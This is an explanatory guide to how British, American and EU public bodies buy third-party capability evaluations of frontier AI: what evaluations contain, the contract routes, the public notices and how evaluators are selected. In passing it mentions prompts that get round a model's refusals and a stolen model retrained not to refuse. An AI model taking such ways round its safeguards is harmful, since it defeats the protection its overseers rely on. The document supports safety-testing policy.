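# How governments buy third-party evaluations of frontier AI, and what the contracts must say about the test environment

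## What is a government buying when it buys an AI capability evaluation?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Governments began to set up public bodies for this kind of testing in 2023. These bodies study frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and they pay outside organisations for part of the work.

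A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while tests of behaviour measure what it usually does. A model may be able to write working attack software but refuse almost everyone who asks for it. Governments care about the ability because refusals are weak protection. A user may find a prompt that gets round them, or a thief may copy the model and train it not to refuse.

### The parts of an evaluation

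An invented cyber exercise shows what goes into a capability evaluation. It is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it uses this format extensively. The post was written before February 2025, but the parts of an evaluation have not changed much since.

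An evaluation's design depends on its threat model, which describes who would do the harm, how they would use the AI model and what damage would follow. A rough threat model might be that a petty criminal uses a model to steal a small firm's customer records. If the criminal is inexperienced, the prompts should be those of an inexperienced person, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with such users. Detailed threat models often draw on secret information about real attackers, so a government may prefer to write the threat model itself.

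The model's task is to reach a file on the firm's database machine, starting from a connection to the firm's public web server. The file holds a random string of characters, called the flag, which stands in for the customer records.

The firm is fictional, so someone has to build its network. The evaluation environment is everything the model can interact with during the test: the computers, networks, accounts, data and tools. Here it might consist of a web server, an employee's workstation and the database machine, plus a fourth computer from which the model launches its attack. Specialists call a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises a cyber range. The range should not connect to the real internet, but in several tests during 2026 it did.

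A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to act on a network. The harness gives the model its task and tools, runs it and records what it does. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it on the attacking computer, returns the result and asks for the next step, until the model submits the flag or runs out of time. Buyers do not always have to pay for a harness, because UK AISI has released its own framework, Inspect, as open-source software.

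The harness also needs access to the model, which usually runs on the developer's computers, and the terms of that access affect the result. The version sold to the public may refuse to attack anything, and the test would then measure only that refusal. Evaluators therefore sometimes ask for reduced-safeguard testing, in which the developer switches off some of its misuse filters to reveal the underlying capability.

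An evaluator's first attempt will probably understate what the model can do. Elicitation is the work of getting the model's best performance through better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts or further training. UK AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to the best performance a well-motivated user might achieve. But if an evaluator refines the prompts on the same tasks used for the final test, the score will be too high, so the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for elicitation and testing.

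Grading is easy in this exercise because a program can compare the submitted string with the real one. It is harder when the answer is an explanation, as in much of biology and chemistry. In those cases, experts write a marking scheme, a second language model applies it, and the experts mark a sample themselves to check the model's marks.

If the model captures the flag in three attempts out of ten, that number means little without a human baseline, which shows how people do on the same exercise. Professional security testers might succeed nearly every time and novices never. Designing the baseline also involves choices, such as how long the volunteers get, whether they may search the internet and whether to pay them to try hard.

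The report then has to turn the records into something an official can use. If it gives only the success rate, the official has to work out what that rate implies. For example, if three successes in ten attempts meant that each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, a criminal who tried ten times would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting in at least once. But a test on a range with no defenders can't show whether a real firm would notice the failed break-ins.

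Other kinds of evaluation include expert red teaming, in which specialists spend days probing a model by hand, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. Uplift studies are slow and costly, but they come closer to testing what a government fears. UK AISI described a tiered approach that begins with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Worrying results lead to a further one to two weeks of partly manual work, and the deepest assessments take several weeks. The amount of labour in an evaluation may therefore vary greatly, even when one supplier does the whole job.

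### Buying the parts separately

A single supplier often does only part of an evaluation, and a government with its own testing team may need to buy only one part. "Buying an evaluation" covers all of the following purchases.

| What the buyer orders | What the contractor delivers | What the buyer still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions or tasks | Tasks, model answers and marking rules | An environment, model access and people to run the tests |
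| A cyber range | A simulated network with weaknesses built in | A threat model for the network to represent, and model access |
| Expert labour | Hours of work by security testers, biologists or other specialists, who may write tasks, probe the model or sit the test as a human baseline | Most of the remaining parts |
| Hosting | Computers on which to run the tests, with isolation and logging | The tasks and the harness |
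| A full test run | Scores and records of what the model did | A judgement of what the scores mean for risk |
| Interpretation | That judgement, perhaps about results that somebody else produced | Results good enough to interpret |

Two contracts with nearly the same title can therefore cover work that has little in common, so comparing their prices would be a mistake. If a government splits the work among several contractors, it also has to make the parts fit together, whether or not it has staff who can do that. A threat model about novices is wasted if the harness gives the AI expert prompts, and a well-built cyber range produces misleading scores if nobody has paid for elicitation.

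A government that buys an evaluation gets evidence about a particular model under particular conditions. No item in the table is a safety certificate. UK AISI considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify anything. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said the institute would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release a system.

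### Buyer, contractor and developer

The evaluation involves three parties. The buyer is the public body that pays, the contractor is the outside organisation that does the evaluation, and the developer is the company that made the model. Each pair may have its own agreement.

The buyer and contractor sign a procurement contract. Its core is the statement of work, which sets out what the contractor must do and deliver and how the buyer will decide whether to accept it. The buyer usually also has an understanding with the developer about access, which is voluntary in Britain and the United States and backed by law in the European Union. The contractor and developer may have terms of use or a confidentiality agreement between them, or no agreement at all. A contractor that only writes tasks for government staff to run may never use the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the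 numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. The evaluator then needs little from the developer beyond a licence. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which the US government's testing centre assessed in 2026.

These agreements are separate, which causes problems. A buyer can require testing with reduced safeguards in the statement of work, but only the developer can reduce them. A contractor can promise the buyer complete test records when it has already promised the developer to keep some of that material confidential. A contract that looks complete may therefore depend on documents that one of its signatories has never seen.

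In this field, "third party" means independent of the developer. So a government institute is a third party when it tests a company's model, and so is the contractor it hires. But the contractor is not independent of the institute, which pays it and sets its questions.

This arrangement differs from a developer hiring its own outside tester, though people often confuse the two. When a developer hires the tester, the developer chooses who does the work, pays for it and decides what the test is about. The tester may be just as skilled and may also work for governments. But UK AISI counts freedom to choose which risks to examine among the benefits of independence, and a tester working to the developer's brief has less of that freedom.

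Governments also test AI products that they plan to use themselves. A tax office considering a chatbot for its helpline wants to know whether the answers are right and whether taxpayers' data will stay private. It tests the finished product with the safeguards on, and it can decline to buy it if the result is poor. These tests check whether a product suits a particular purpose, while a capability evaluation examines what anyone might do with the model. The same public body may do both kinds of work. NIST, the US standards agency, lists an agreement under which its AI centre supports evaluation at the procurement stage for the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

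### The three main public bodies

The British government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to succeed its Frontier AI Taskforce. The institute's job was to evaluate advanced models, do safety research and share information, and the government stated that it was not a regulator. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* focused its remit on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and dropped bias and freedom of speech, although the responsible minister insisted that the institute's work would not change. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records.

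The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce presented as a break with regulation imposed in the name of security. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October Reuters was using the present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical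 weapons. It also assesses foreign models.

The US centre for AI safety is a small buyer. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and noted that it had no permanent director. The report, from early November, also said the centre no longer published its research. That claim now needs qualifying, because NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) put the centre's draft guidance on uplift studies out for public comment later that month.

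The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Its role has grown since the Commission created it early that year. The Act's duties for developers of these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Unlike the other two buyers, the AI Office belongs to a regulator, so an evaluation it commissions could become evidence in an enforcement case.

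### Why governments want evidence from outside the developer

In 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and the UK government complained that outsiders could not verify the results and that no common standard of quality applied. Developers know their models better than anyone, but they also have a stake in the results, which is the first reason to pay someone else to test them. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or pay for new safeguards. Even an honest developer may therefore stop too early, because testers can always try harder to elicit a capability, and a low score from a half-hearted attempt looks the same as a low score from a weak model. Someone with no stake in the release date has less reason to stop early.

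Governments also know things that companies do not. The UK government argued that only governments can evaluate national-security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Taken literally, that would exclude most contractors as well as the developers, yet the same document planned for evaluations in partnership with external organisations. The two positions are consistent only if government keeps the secret parts of the threat model and the interpretation of results, while others build the tasks and environments.

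A government can also use the evidence for decisions that a developer does not have to make, such as whether to warn hospitals about a new kind of attack or whether to change the law. It would want its own understanding of the technology for these decisions even if every company reported candidly.

An outside evaluation is not necessarily a better measurement than the developer's own. An evaluator with two weeks and limited access may well elicit less from a model than the developer's staff did, and UK AISI describes independent evaluations as a complement to internal ones. A body that is independent of the developer can also still be subject to political pressure. In October Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the centre's findings might be altered or muted in deference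 to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A contractor working for such a body may have no say in whether its results are made public, even if its measurements are sound.

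## Which public bodies buy evaluations, and through what kinds of contract?

UK AISI, the US testing centre and the AI Office all pay outside organisations for evaluation work, but they order it in different ways. UK AISI mostly places separate orders with suppliers on an existing list. The US testing centre set up standing agreements that let it order work as needed. The AI Office divided three years of work into six parts and invited bids for all of them at once.

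Much of the public record consists of notices, the short announcements that buyers publish when they plan, advertise or award a contract. A notice usually gives the contract's value, dates and procurement procedure, with a paragraph or two about the work. An award notice also includes the winner's name.

### British contracts

Until July 2026 UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which did its buying. In an early purchase, in January 2024, DSIT agreed to pay FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, £235,084 for "tool-enabled bio evals" (DSIT, 2024). These presumably test what a model can do in biology when it has software tools. The contract was a direct award, meaning that it was made without competition. The law allowed this if, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work. DSIT stated that this was the case but did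 not give the reasons. It published the notice on the day it concluded the contract, so a rival would have learned of it too late to bid.

Newer British rules require buyers to announce most direct awards in advance, in a "transparency notice". The government published one for its Centre for AI Measurement on its procurement website, Find a Tender (2026), on 7 January 2026. The centre will develop new ways to test AI systems, with a focus on highly capable ones. The contract details followed on Find a Tender (2026) five weeks later.

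In an open tender, any supplier may bid. DSIT used one in August 2024 to find help with the institute's chemistry and biology tests. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) put the value at £950,000 for 12 months, with a six-month extension if both sides agreed. The supplier would help to check automated graders against experts' marks, support human uplift studies and provide "compliance evaluations", which probably test whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Suppliers had one month to bid, and DSIT reserved the right not to award a contract. Another notice, DSIT's *AISI ChemBio*, describes very similar work on automated benchmarks and uplift studies, and may record the result of this tender.

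DSIT has more often used call-offs, which are single orders under an existing arrangement, in this case RM6200. RM6200 is a "dynamic purchasing system" for AI services, an electronic list that suppliers can apply to join at any time. A department can then invite bids from the listed suppliers in the relevant category without having to advertise to the whole market. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* records that the institute used RM6200 for a set of automated chemistry and biology benchmarks. The institute also used it for much of its cyber work.

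Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, won an order for capture-the-flag exercises, according to DSIT's award notice (2025). Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, won one for a cyber range about critical national infrastructure (DSIT, 2025), and SpecOpsInc of Seattle won one for a cyber range about enterprise networks (DSIT, 2025). UK AISI also bought evaluations less directly, by paying a small company, Smarter Society, to administer a fund for outside evaluations "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). The latest order in the table went to the research institute RAND Europe for methods of monitoring the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026). It is not a capability evaluation, but it shows how UK AISI was buying at the end of 2025.

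| Work | Supplier | Value | Bids closed | Award | Notice published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | Rethink Priorities | £545,000 | 22 August 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 2 October 2025 |
| Cyber range, critical infrastructure | Hack The Box | £590,500 | 4 October 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Administration of an evaluation fund | Smarter Society | £2.3 million | 9 October 2024 | 21 October 2024 | 9 October 2025 |
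| Cyber range, enterprise networks | SpecOpsInc | £999,600 | 20 December 2024 | 10 January 2025 | 26 June 2025 |
| Methods for monitoring infrastructure risks | RAND Europe | £348,959 | 5 December 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 29 January 2026 |

Call-offs aren't always quick, despite their reputation for speed. DSIT chose Smarter Society 12 days after bids closed, but it took more than three months to choose Rethink Priorities.

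The public learned about most of these orders late. The notice for the capture-the-flag exercises appeared two days after the contract ended, and the one for the evaluation fund appeared almost a year after the award. DSIT also filed the capture-the-flag order under the industry code for surveillance systems, where few people looking for AI evaluations would search.

DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a larger call-off, a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK concluded on 1 July 2025 and published two days later. Eighteen suppliers bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized, although the official form classes the contract as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition". That phrase means only that DSIT invited bids through RM6200 rather than through a public advertisement.

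The same notice gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million, half the final value. DSIT did not explain the difference, and it marked the contract as having no options, which are rights to buy more later. It described the work broadly, as support for research and evaluations that would inform decisions about AI security risks. That may let the institute redirect the work as models change, but an outsider can't tell from the description what the £5 million buys.

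### The planned British framework

In January 2025 DSIT announced a plan for its own framework. Under a framework, the buyer agrees general terms with a group of suppliers and places orders on those terms for several years. A traditional framework admits no new suppliers once it begins, whereas a dynamic purchasing system keeps admitting them.

DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) estimated the framework's value at £19.5 million over three years, including any extensions. The department wanted suppliers for chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, autonomous systems, persuasion and deception, criminal misuse and several other fields, as well as firms that could recruit people for studies. Suppliers would have to handle official material marked as sensitive and meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic cybersecurity standard.

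The announcement invited suppliers to market engagement, in which a buyer consults them before deciding what to ask for. DSIT planned an online meeting for 6 February to explain how to sell to the institute and hear suppliers' views on the proposal. It then held an industry day in London on 19 March. DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025) asked for suppliers who could develop evaluations, run studies with human participants, build cyber ranges or improve elicitation, including by further training of models. The institute chose whom to admit but stressed that attendance would not count as pre-qualification for any contract.

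DSIT expected to open the framework to bids on 1 May 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. The orders to Rethink Priorities UK in July and RAND Europe in December both went through a dynamic purchasing system, so the framework had evidently not replaced that system by the end of the year. DSIT may have dropped the plan, delayed it or run both side by side.

### One British purchase in detail

The order for the critical infrastructure range is easier to follow than most, because DSIT published the contract's order form as well as a notice. The department wanted networks and scenarios resembling what an AI agent would face in an attack on critical national infrastructure, from the first break-in to the end. The supplier had to deliver:

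- a specification for a range that works with Inspect, the institute's testing software
- specifications for the tasks within it
- a solver for each task, to show that the task is possible
- an automated grader
- human baselines, with estimates of the expertise that each task needs

The supplier did not have to build an AI agent. It had to keep the task details away from any model whose conversations are logged, presumably because logged tasks could end up in training data.

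Bids closed on 4 October 2024. DSIT's *Order Form* (2024) is dated 6 November, but Hack The Box's chief operating officer and the institute's director signed it on 12 December. Work was due to start on 2 January 2025, about three months after bids closed.

The order form is short because most of its terms come from RM6200. It lists standard schedules on insurance, data processing, security, business continuity and other matters, which become part of the contract. If the documents conflict, the order form prevails, and the supplier's bid ranks last. Hack The Box could not add its own terms.

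Five special terms adapt this standard contract to the job. The first requires Hack The Box to sign a security aspects letter, which normally sets out what information is sensitive and how to protect it. DSIT blacked out the next three. The fifth lets Hack The Box send an invoice after the preparatory phase and another after each scenario, and DSIT approves payment when a scenario is successfully complete. Paying by scenario lets DSIT refuse to pay for one that doesn't work and still accept the others. The order form doesn't define successful completion, but the definition may be in the specification, a separate schedule that is not in the published file.

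The parties signed the form with some parts unfinished. It provides for service credits, which are deductions for poor performance, but their details were still to be confirmed, and the cap on them reads "[Insert £value]". The form has the order ending on 31 March 2025 and estimates first-year charges of £754,166.25 to calculate liability, whereas the award notice gives an end date of 30 June and a value of £590,500. An extension could account for the different dates, but neither document explains the different amounts.

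DSIT used almost the same list of deliverables for the enterprise network range. According to the notice, that contract ran for seven weeks, from 13 March to 30 April 2025. That is very little time to design realistic networks, write solvers and graders, and test people on the tasks. SpecOpsInc may have had suitable material already, or the official dates may not reflect when the work was done.

### American ordering agreements

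American agencies often start with a sources-sought notice, in which they describe a possible need and ask suppliers whether they could meet it. This is market research, so the agency promises no contract and suppliers don't submit binding bids. US government notices have covered hosting for evaluations and tests of models' ability to do AI research. The best-documented American purchase of chemistry and biology evaluations, though, was made through a set of basic ordering agreements.

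A basic ordering agreement contains the terms for future orders, including the kind of work the agency may want and how the parties will set the price. It does not commit the agency to buy anything, and a contract to do the work arises only when the agency places an order and the supplier accepts it.

NIST announced the purchase on 22 April 2025, when its testing centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) said NIST would sign several one-year agreements, each with four optional one-year extensions. Suppliers would provide or develop resources for testing frontier models "on an as needed basis". NIST chose full and open competition, so any qualified supplier could make an offer, under a simplified procedure for commercial services.

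NIST published, or planned to publish, the full request about a week later, and suppliers could ask questions only after that. NIST answered them in an amendment that every bidder could read. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* records that a later amendment changed the statement of work. Offers were due by 17 June, and an award notice followed.

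When NIST first announced the purchase, it still needed approvals under President Trump's order on government cost efficiency. It warned that it could not make an award without them, and that it would not reimburse suppliers for the cost of preparing an offer if it had to cancel.

These agreements suit a testing centre that doesn't know which model it will have to examine next, or when. NIST can agree the legal terms once and order new questions when a developer offers a model for testing. But suppliers may keep experts available for orders that never come. The public can tell from an award who is eligible for work, but not what the centre has ordered. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, mentions an earlier award from CAISI for biological evaluations but doesn't say whether it came through these agreements.

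### The European tender

The AI Office made a much larger single purchase. Its notice, in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, ties the work directly to enforcement. The Act lets the office monitor whether developers comply, evaluate their models and investigate systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The office wanted technical help from contractors with these tasks.

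The Commission told suppliers about the tender before opening it. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported the total value, €9,080,000, and passed on the invitation to sign up for further details. The tender opened in July 2025 with a deadline of 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and the EU's Digital Europe Programme funded it. At least one contractor started in January 2026, which left it about seven months to prepare before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August.

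The Commission split the tender into six lots that different suppliers can win. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives budgets for the first three. The other three share the remaining €3.48 million.

| Lot | Subject | Budget | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
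| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Not confirmed |
| 3 | Loss of control, for example over a deceptive or highly autonomous model | €1.8 million | Not confirmed |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Part of the remainder | Lead not confirmed; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Part of the remainder | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software and infrastructure for testing AI agents | Part of the remainder | Not confirmed |

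The first five lots involve much the same tasks. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm might occur and what level of risk should cause concern. It relates existing public evaluations to those harms and risk levels, and develops new evaluations that stay private to the Commission. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template for assessing the risk. After that, it briefs the office regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques, and carries out red teaming or uplift studies on request.

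A team led by FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, won the first lot. The organisation's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI contributes red teaming and SaferAI risk modelling. SecureBio will supply existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones where there are gaps, and provide human baselines.

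The budget looks modest for all of this work. Spread over three years, €1.8 million is €600,000 a year for six organisations. Ordering many uplift studies from this lot would probably leave the Commission with less for the rest of the work.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. Their project runs until the end of 2028. They will design risk models, evaluations and a technical compliance toolkit.

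Dividing the tender by risk meant the Commission could hire biologists for one lot and social scientists for another, instead of finding one supplier with expertise in every risk. Lot 6 provides software, cloud support and methods for running tests across the different risks, with a focus on AI agents. Someone will have to adapt any tests from the other lots that don't run on that software.

In July 2026 the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included plans for a further purchase or grant, through a call to establish an EU capacity for evaluating AI models. The capacity must cover cybersecurity, and the target is 2027. The Commission was concerned that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The new capacity would support the AI Office and help developers meet their obligations, but would not certify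 models. Britain has also relied on foreign evaluators, as the orders to FutureHouse and SpecOpsInc show.

### Research agreements, grants and bounties

Governments can also get evaluation work done without an ordinary purchase, through a research agreement in which a public laboratory and an outside partner work together and share what they learn. Under the usual American form, a cooperative research and development agreement, the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay the partner. This works well when both sides want the results, for example when developing a new testing method. It is a poor way to get a particular product by a particular date, because a partner that loses interest would lose no fee by stopping work.

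A grant pays for a project that the researcher proposes. The AISI Challenge Fund, which DSIT (2025) advertised in July 2025, offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project to experts anywhere in the world. The institute published its priorities but welcomed other ideas for making AI safe and secure. Applicants had about four weeks to apply. A grant makes sense when the funder doesn't know what the best test would look like, and a researcher might. It makes less sense when the government needs results within two weeks, before a developer releases a model, because the researcher can usually change the project's direction along the way.

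A bounty is a payment for finished work that meets published rules. A government could offer a fixed sum for each new cyber task that a skilled person can solve and current models cannot. People unknown to the buyer could contribute, and the government would pay nothing for failed attempts. But the published rules reveal what the government is looking for, and whoever writes a winning task knows its answer. Bounties therefore suit tests of general skills better than tests based on secret information about attackers. The buyer also has to check every submission, which could take more expert time than writing the tasks.

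### Choosing between the routes

The table compares the routes in their usual forms. Individual contracts differ, as the British call-offs show.

| Route | Competition | Speed | Flexibility | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct award | None | Fast | Depends on the contract | A notice, sometimes only after the deal |
| Open tender | Any supplier | Slow | Low, unless the contract includes work on request | The requirement, before bids are due |
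| Call-off from a dynamic purchasing system | Suppliers on a list that stays open | Weeks to months | High, because each order is separate | Often little until after the award |
| Framework | Suppliers chosen at the start, for each order or by rotation | Slow to set up, then fast | High within its scope | More about the framework than the orders |
| Basic ordering agreement | Open at the start, often narrower for each order | Slow to set up, then fast | High, with no duty to order | The original request, but less about orders |
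| Research agreement | Often none | Depends on negotiation | High if both sides agree | Often little |
| Grant | Any eligible applicant | Usually months | High for the researcher, low for the funder | The terms and priorities, and often the results |
| Bounty | Anyone who meets the rules | Fast for small tasks | Low once the rules are out | The rules and the prize |

The best type of contract depends mainly on how precisely the buyer can describe what it wants. DSIT could describe a cyber range in a few lines and pay for each scenario as it arrived, so a separate order made sense. A fixed order would be harder to write for tests of a model that doesn't exist yet. An ordering agreement handles that better, and so does the European approach of including work on request in a longer contract.

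Speed matters more here than in most public purchasing because models change quickly. Bidders for the European tender wrote their offers in the summer of 2025 for contracts that run until about the end of 2028, and no one could have listed then all the abilities that would need testing by the end of the contracts. The regular briefings and the work on request let the AI Office adapt somewhat, but only within the budget for each lot.

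An open tender lets small and unfamiliar organisations compete, but it also reveals what the government plans to test. For the chemistry and biology tender, DSIT included only an excerpt of the deliverables in the notice and put the rest on its procurement portal. This did little to keep the details secret, because the notice offered free and unrestricted access to the documents on the portal. A buyer with sensitive requirements would do better to describe the kind of work in public and give the details only to suppliers it has vetted.

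### Which documents are public

The British notices are easy to obtain, and DSIT has published some of the contracts behind them. In the Hack The Box order form, it blacked out personal details, three special terms and the list of commercially sensitive information. It withheld two of those terms under the exemption for personal information, a surprising reason to hide contract terms. In another order form, AISI left visible a special term that gives it ownership of the intellectual property. When DSIT announced the award for a project to build non-public capture-the-flag exercises, it noted that it had released redacted documents for that project too.

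American contracts are better documented before an award than after it. NIST undertook to publish the request, the amendments and all the questions and answers for its ordering agreements, but individual orders are harder to trace. The European notice describes the tasks for each group of contractors in some detail, but only the Commission will see the new evaluation tools. Grant programmes can be more open than either. The Challenge Fund published its full terms and conditions before anyone applied.

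The published file for the Hack The Box range does not include the statement of work, which is the most useful document for judging an evaluation contract. The order form incorporates a security schedule and requires a security aspects letter. Either could contain rules about isolating the range, but the published pages don't show whether they do.

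## How should a buyer choose an evaluator and keep it independent?

British and European buyers usually apply selection criteria, such as suitable experience and security arrangements, to decide who may compete, and then award criteria to decide which bid wins. For the £5 million research contract that went to Rethink Priorities UK, DSIT gave 70% of the marks for quality, 20% for price and 10% for social value, which means wider benefits to society, such as apprenticeships.

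### How far a cheap bid can catch up

DSIT's notice gives the weights but not the formula for scoring prices. A common formula gives the cheapest bid full marks for price and the others a proportionate share, so a bid that costs twice as much gets half the marks. The table applies this formula to two invented bids.

| Criterion | Maximum | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 70 | 59.5 (marked 85 out of 100) | 49 (marked 70 out of 100) |
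| Price | 20 | 15 (£4 million) | 20 (£3 million) |
| Social value | 10 | 6 (marked 60 out of 100) | 6 (marked 60 out of 100) |
| Total | 100 | 80.5 | 75 |

Bid B is a quarter cheaper than A, which recovers 5 of the 10.5 points it lost on quality. To win, B would have had to bid below £1.9 million, less than half of A's price. If the weights had been 40% for quality and 50% for price, B would have won by 84 points to 77.5.

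A high weight for quality does little if the people marking the bids can't tell a strong bid from a weak one. Suppose they cautiously gave A 80 out of 100 for quality and B 75. A's weighted lead on quality would shrink to 3.5 points, and B would win on price. This could easily happen with evaluations, because a weak supplier can describe good methods without being able to carry them out.

A buyer can protect itself by setting a minimum mark for quality and rejecting any bid below it, whatever the price. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking technical adequacy, security, expertise and staffing first, and comparing costs only among the bids that pass. The paper is about licensed bodies that would verify AI systems, but the advice fits government contracts too. A cheap evaluation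 that fails to bring out a model's full capabilities can be worse than none, because officials may take the low score as a sign that the model is safe.

### What competence looks like on paper

Subject expertise is the easiest kind of competence to check. The buyer can ask who would do the work and whether their experience fits the threat model. For example, a test about viruses needs virologists, and a test about network break-ins needs penetration testers. The contract should name these people and require the buyer's consent to replace them. Otherwise the experts in the bid may never work on the project. Experience in one field is also weak evidence of competence in another. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving evaluators only for defined kinds of work, so a firm approved to test AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to test cyber capabilities.

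A contractor may need staff with security clearance to read a threat model based on secret intelligence, and vetting can take months. A buyer that demands clearance by the bid deadline favours companies that already work for defence or intelligence agencies, and may shut out foreign specialists. The buyer could instead demand clearance only for the people who need it, by the date they need it, though vetting may then delay the work.

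A record of elicitation is harder to judge. A list of models that the bidder has tested shows little. A case in which the bidder raised a model's score is more useful, if it gives the scores before and after and the time and computing power used. Better still, the buyer could hold a trial in which each shortlisted bidder has a week to get the best performance from the same openly available model on a few unpublished tasks. Forensic laboratories already use proficiency tests, and Kalkar and colleagues propose them for AI evaluators, with some hidden among routine work. The buyer should pay the finalists for their time, or small organisations may not be able to take part.

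Engineering capacity includes having enough people to build and repair test environments, and being able to run many attempts at once and keep complete records. The buyer can ask for code and logs from an earlier job, with confidential parts removed. It should also ask what went wrong on that job, because a bidder that has run many tests and reports no failures has probably not looked hard for them.

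Few organisations are strong in all these areas. A consortium can combine their strengths, as the FAR.AI team did for the AI Office's work on chemical and biological risks. Kalkar and colleagues would allow this as long as one lead organisation remains accountable.

### Qualifications and standards for evaluators

A buyer can't insist on a certified AI evaluator the way it can insist on a qualified accountant to audit accounts. Kalkar and colleagues point out that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

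The British government has started to work on them. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers the whole business of checking AI systems, which employs far more people than frontier evaluation does. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), an account by a professional body for accountants, the department considered these options:

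- **Certifying or registering individuals.** This would give staff a recognised credential, but DSIT thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body.
- **Certifying particular processes, such as a bias audit.** This could quickly make work more consistent. But cost and delay put many firms off a similar scheme in cybersecurity.
- **Accrediting whole organisations.** The national accreditation body would assess their competence and impartiality, but it has few technical standards to assess them against.

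DSIT decided to start with a consortium, which launched in June 2026 and is chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework among the planned outputs. Both were still in progress in September, when techUK's *One year on* (2026) noted that the industry had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. Certification is supposed to come later, starting with AI auditing. British buyers therefore can't yet use the code, the framework or certification to choose an evaluator. A qualification designed for the wider industry also may not test skills such as elicitation.

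The European AI Office is also looking for requirements on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators. Its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the subject, tentatively scheduled for 15 July 2026. The office wanted people who had done in-depth evaluations, such as red teaming, uplift studies or tests with access to a model's internals, or who had written influential work on governing them. It is unclear what followed the call.

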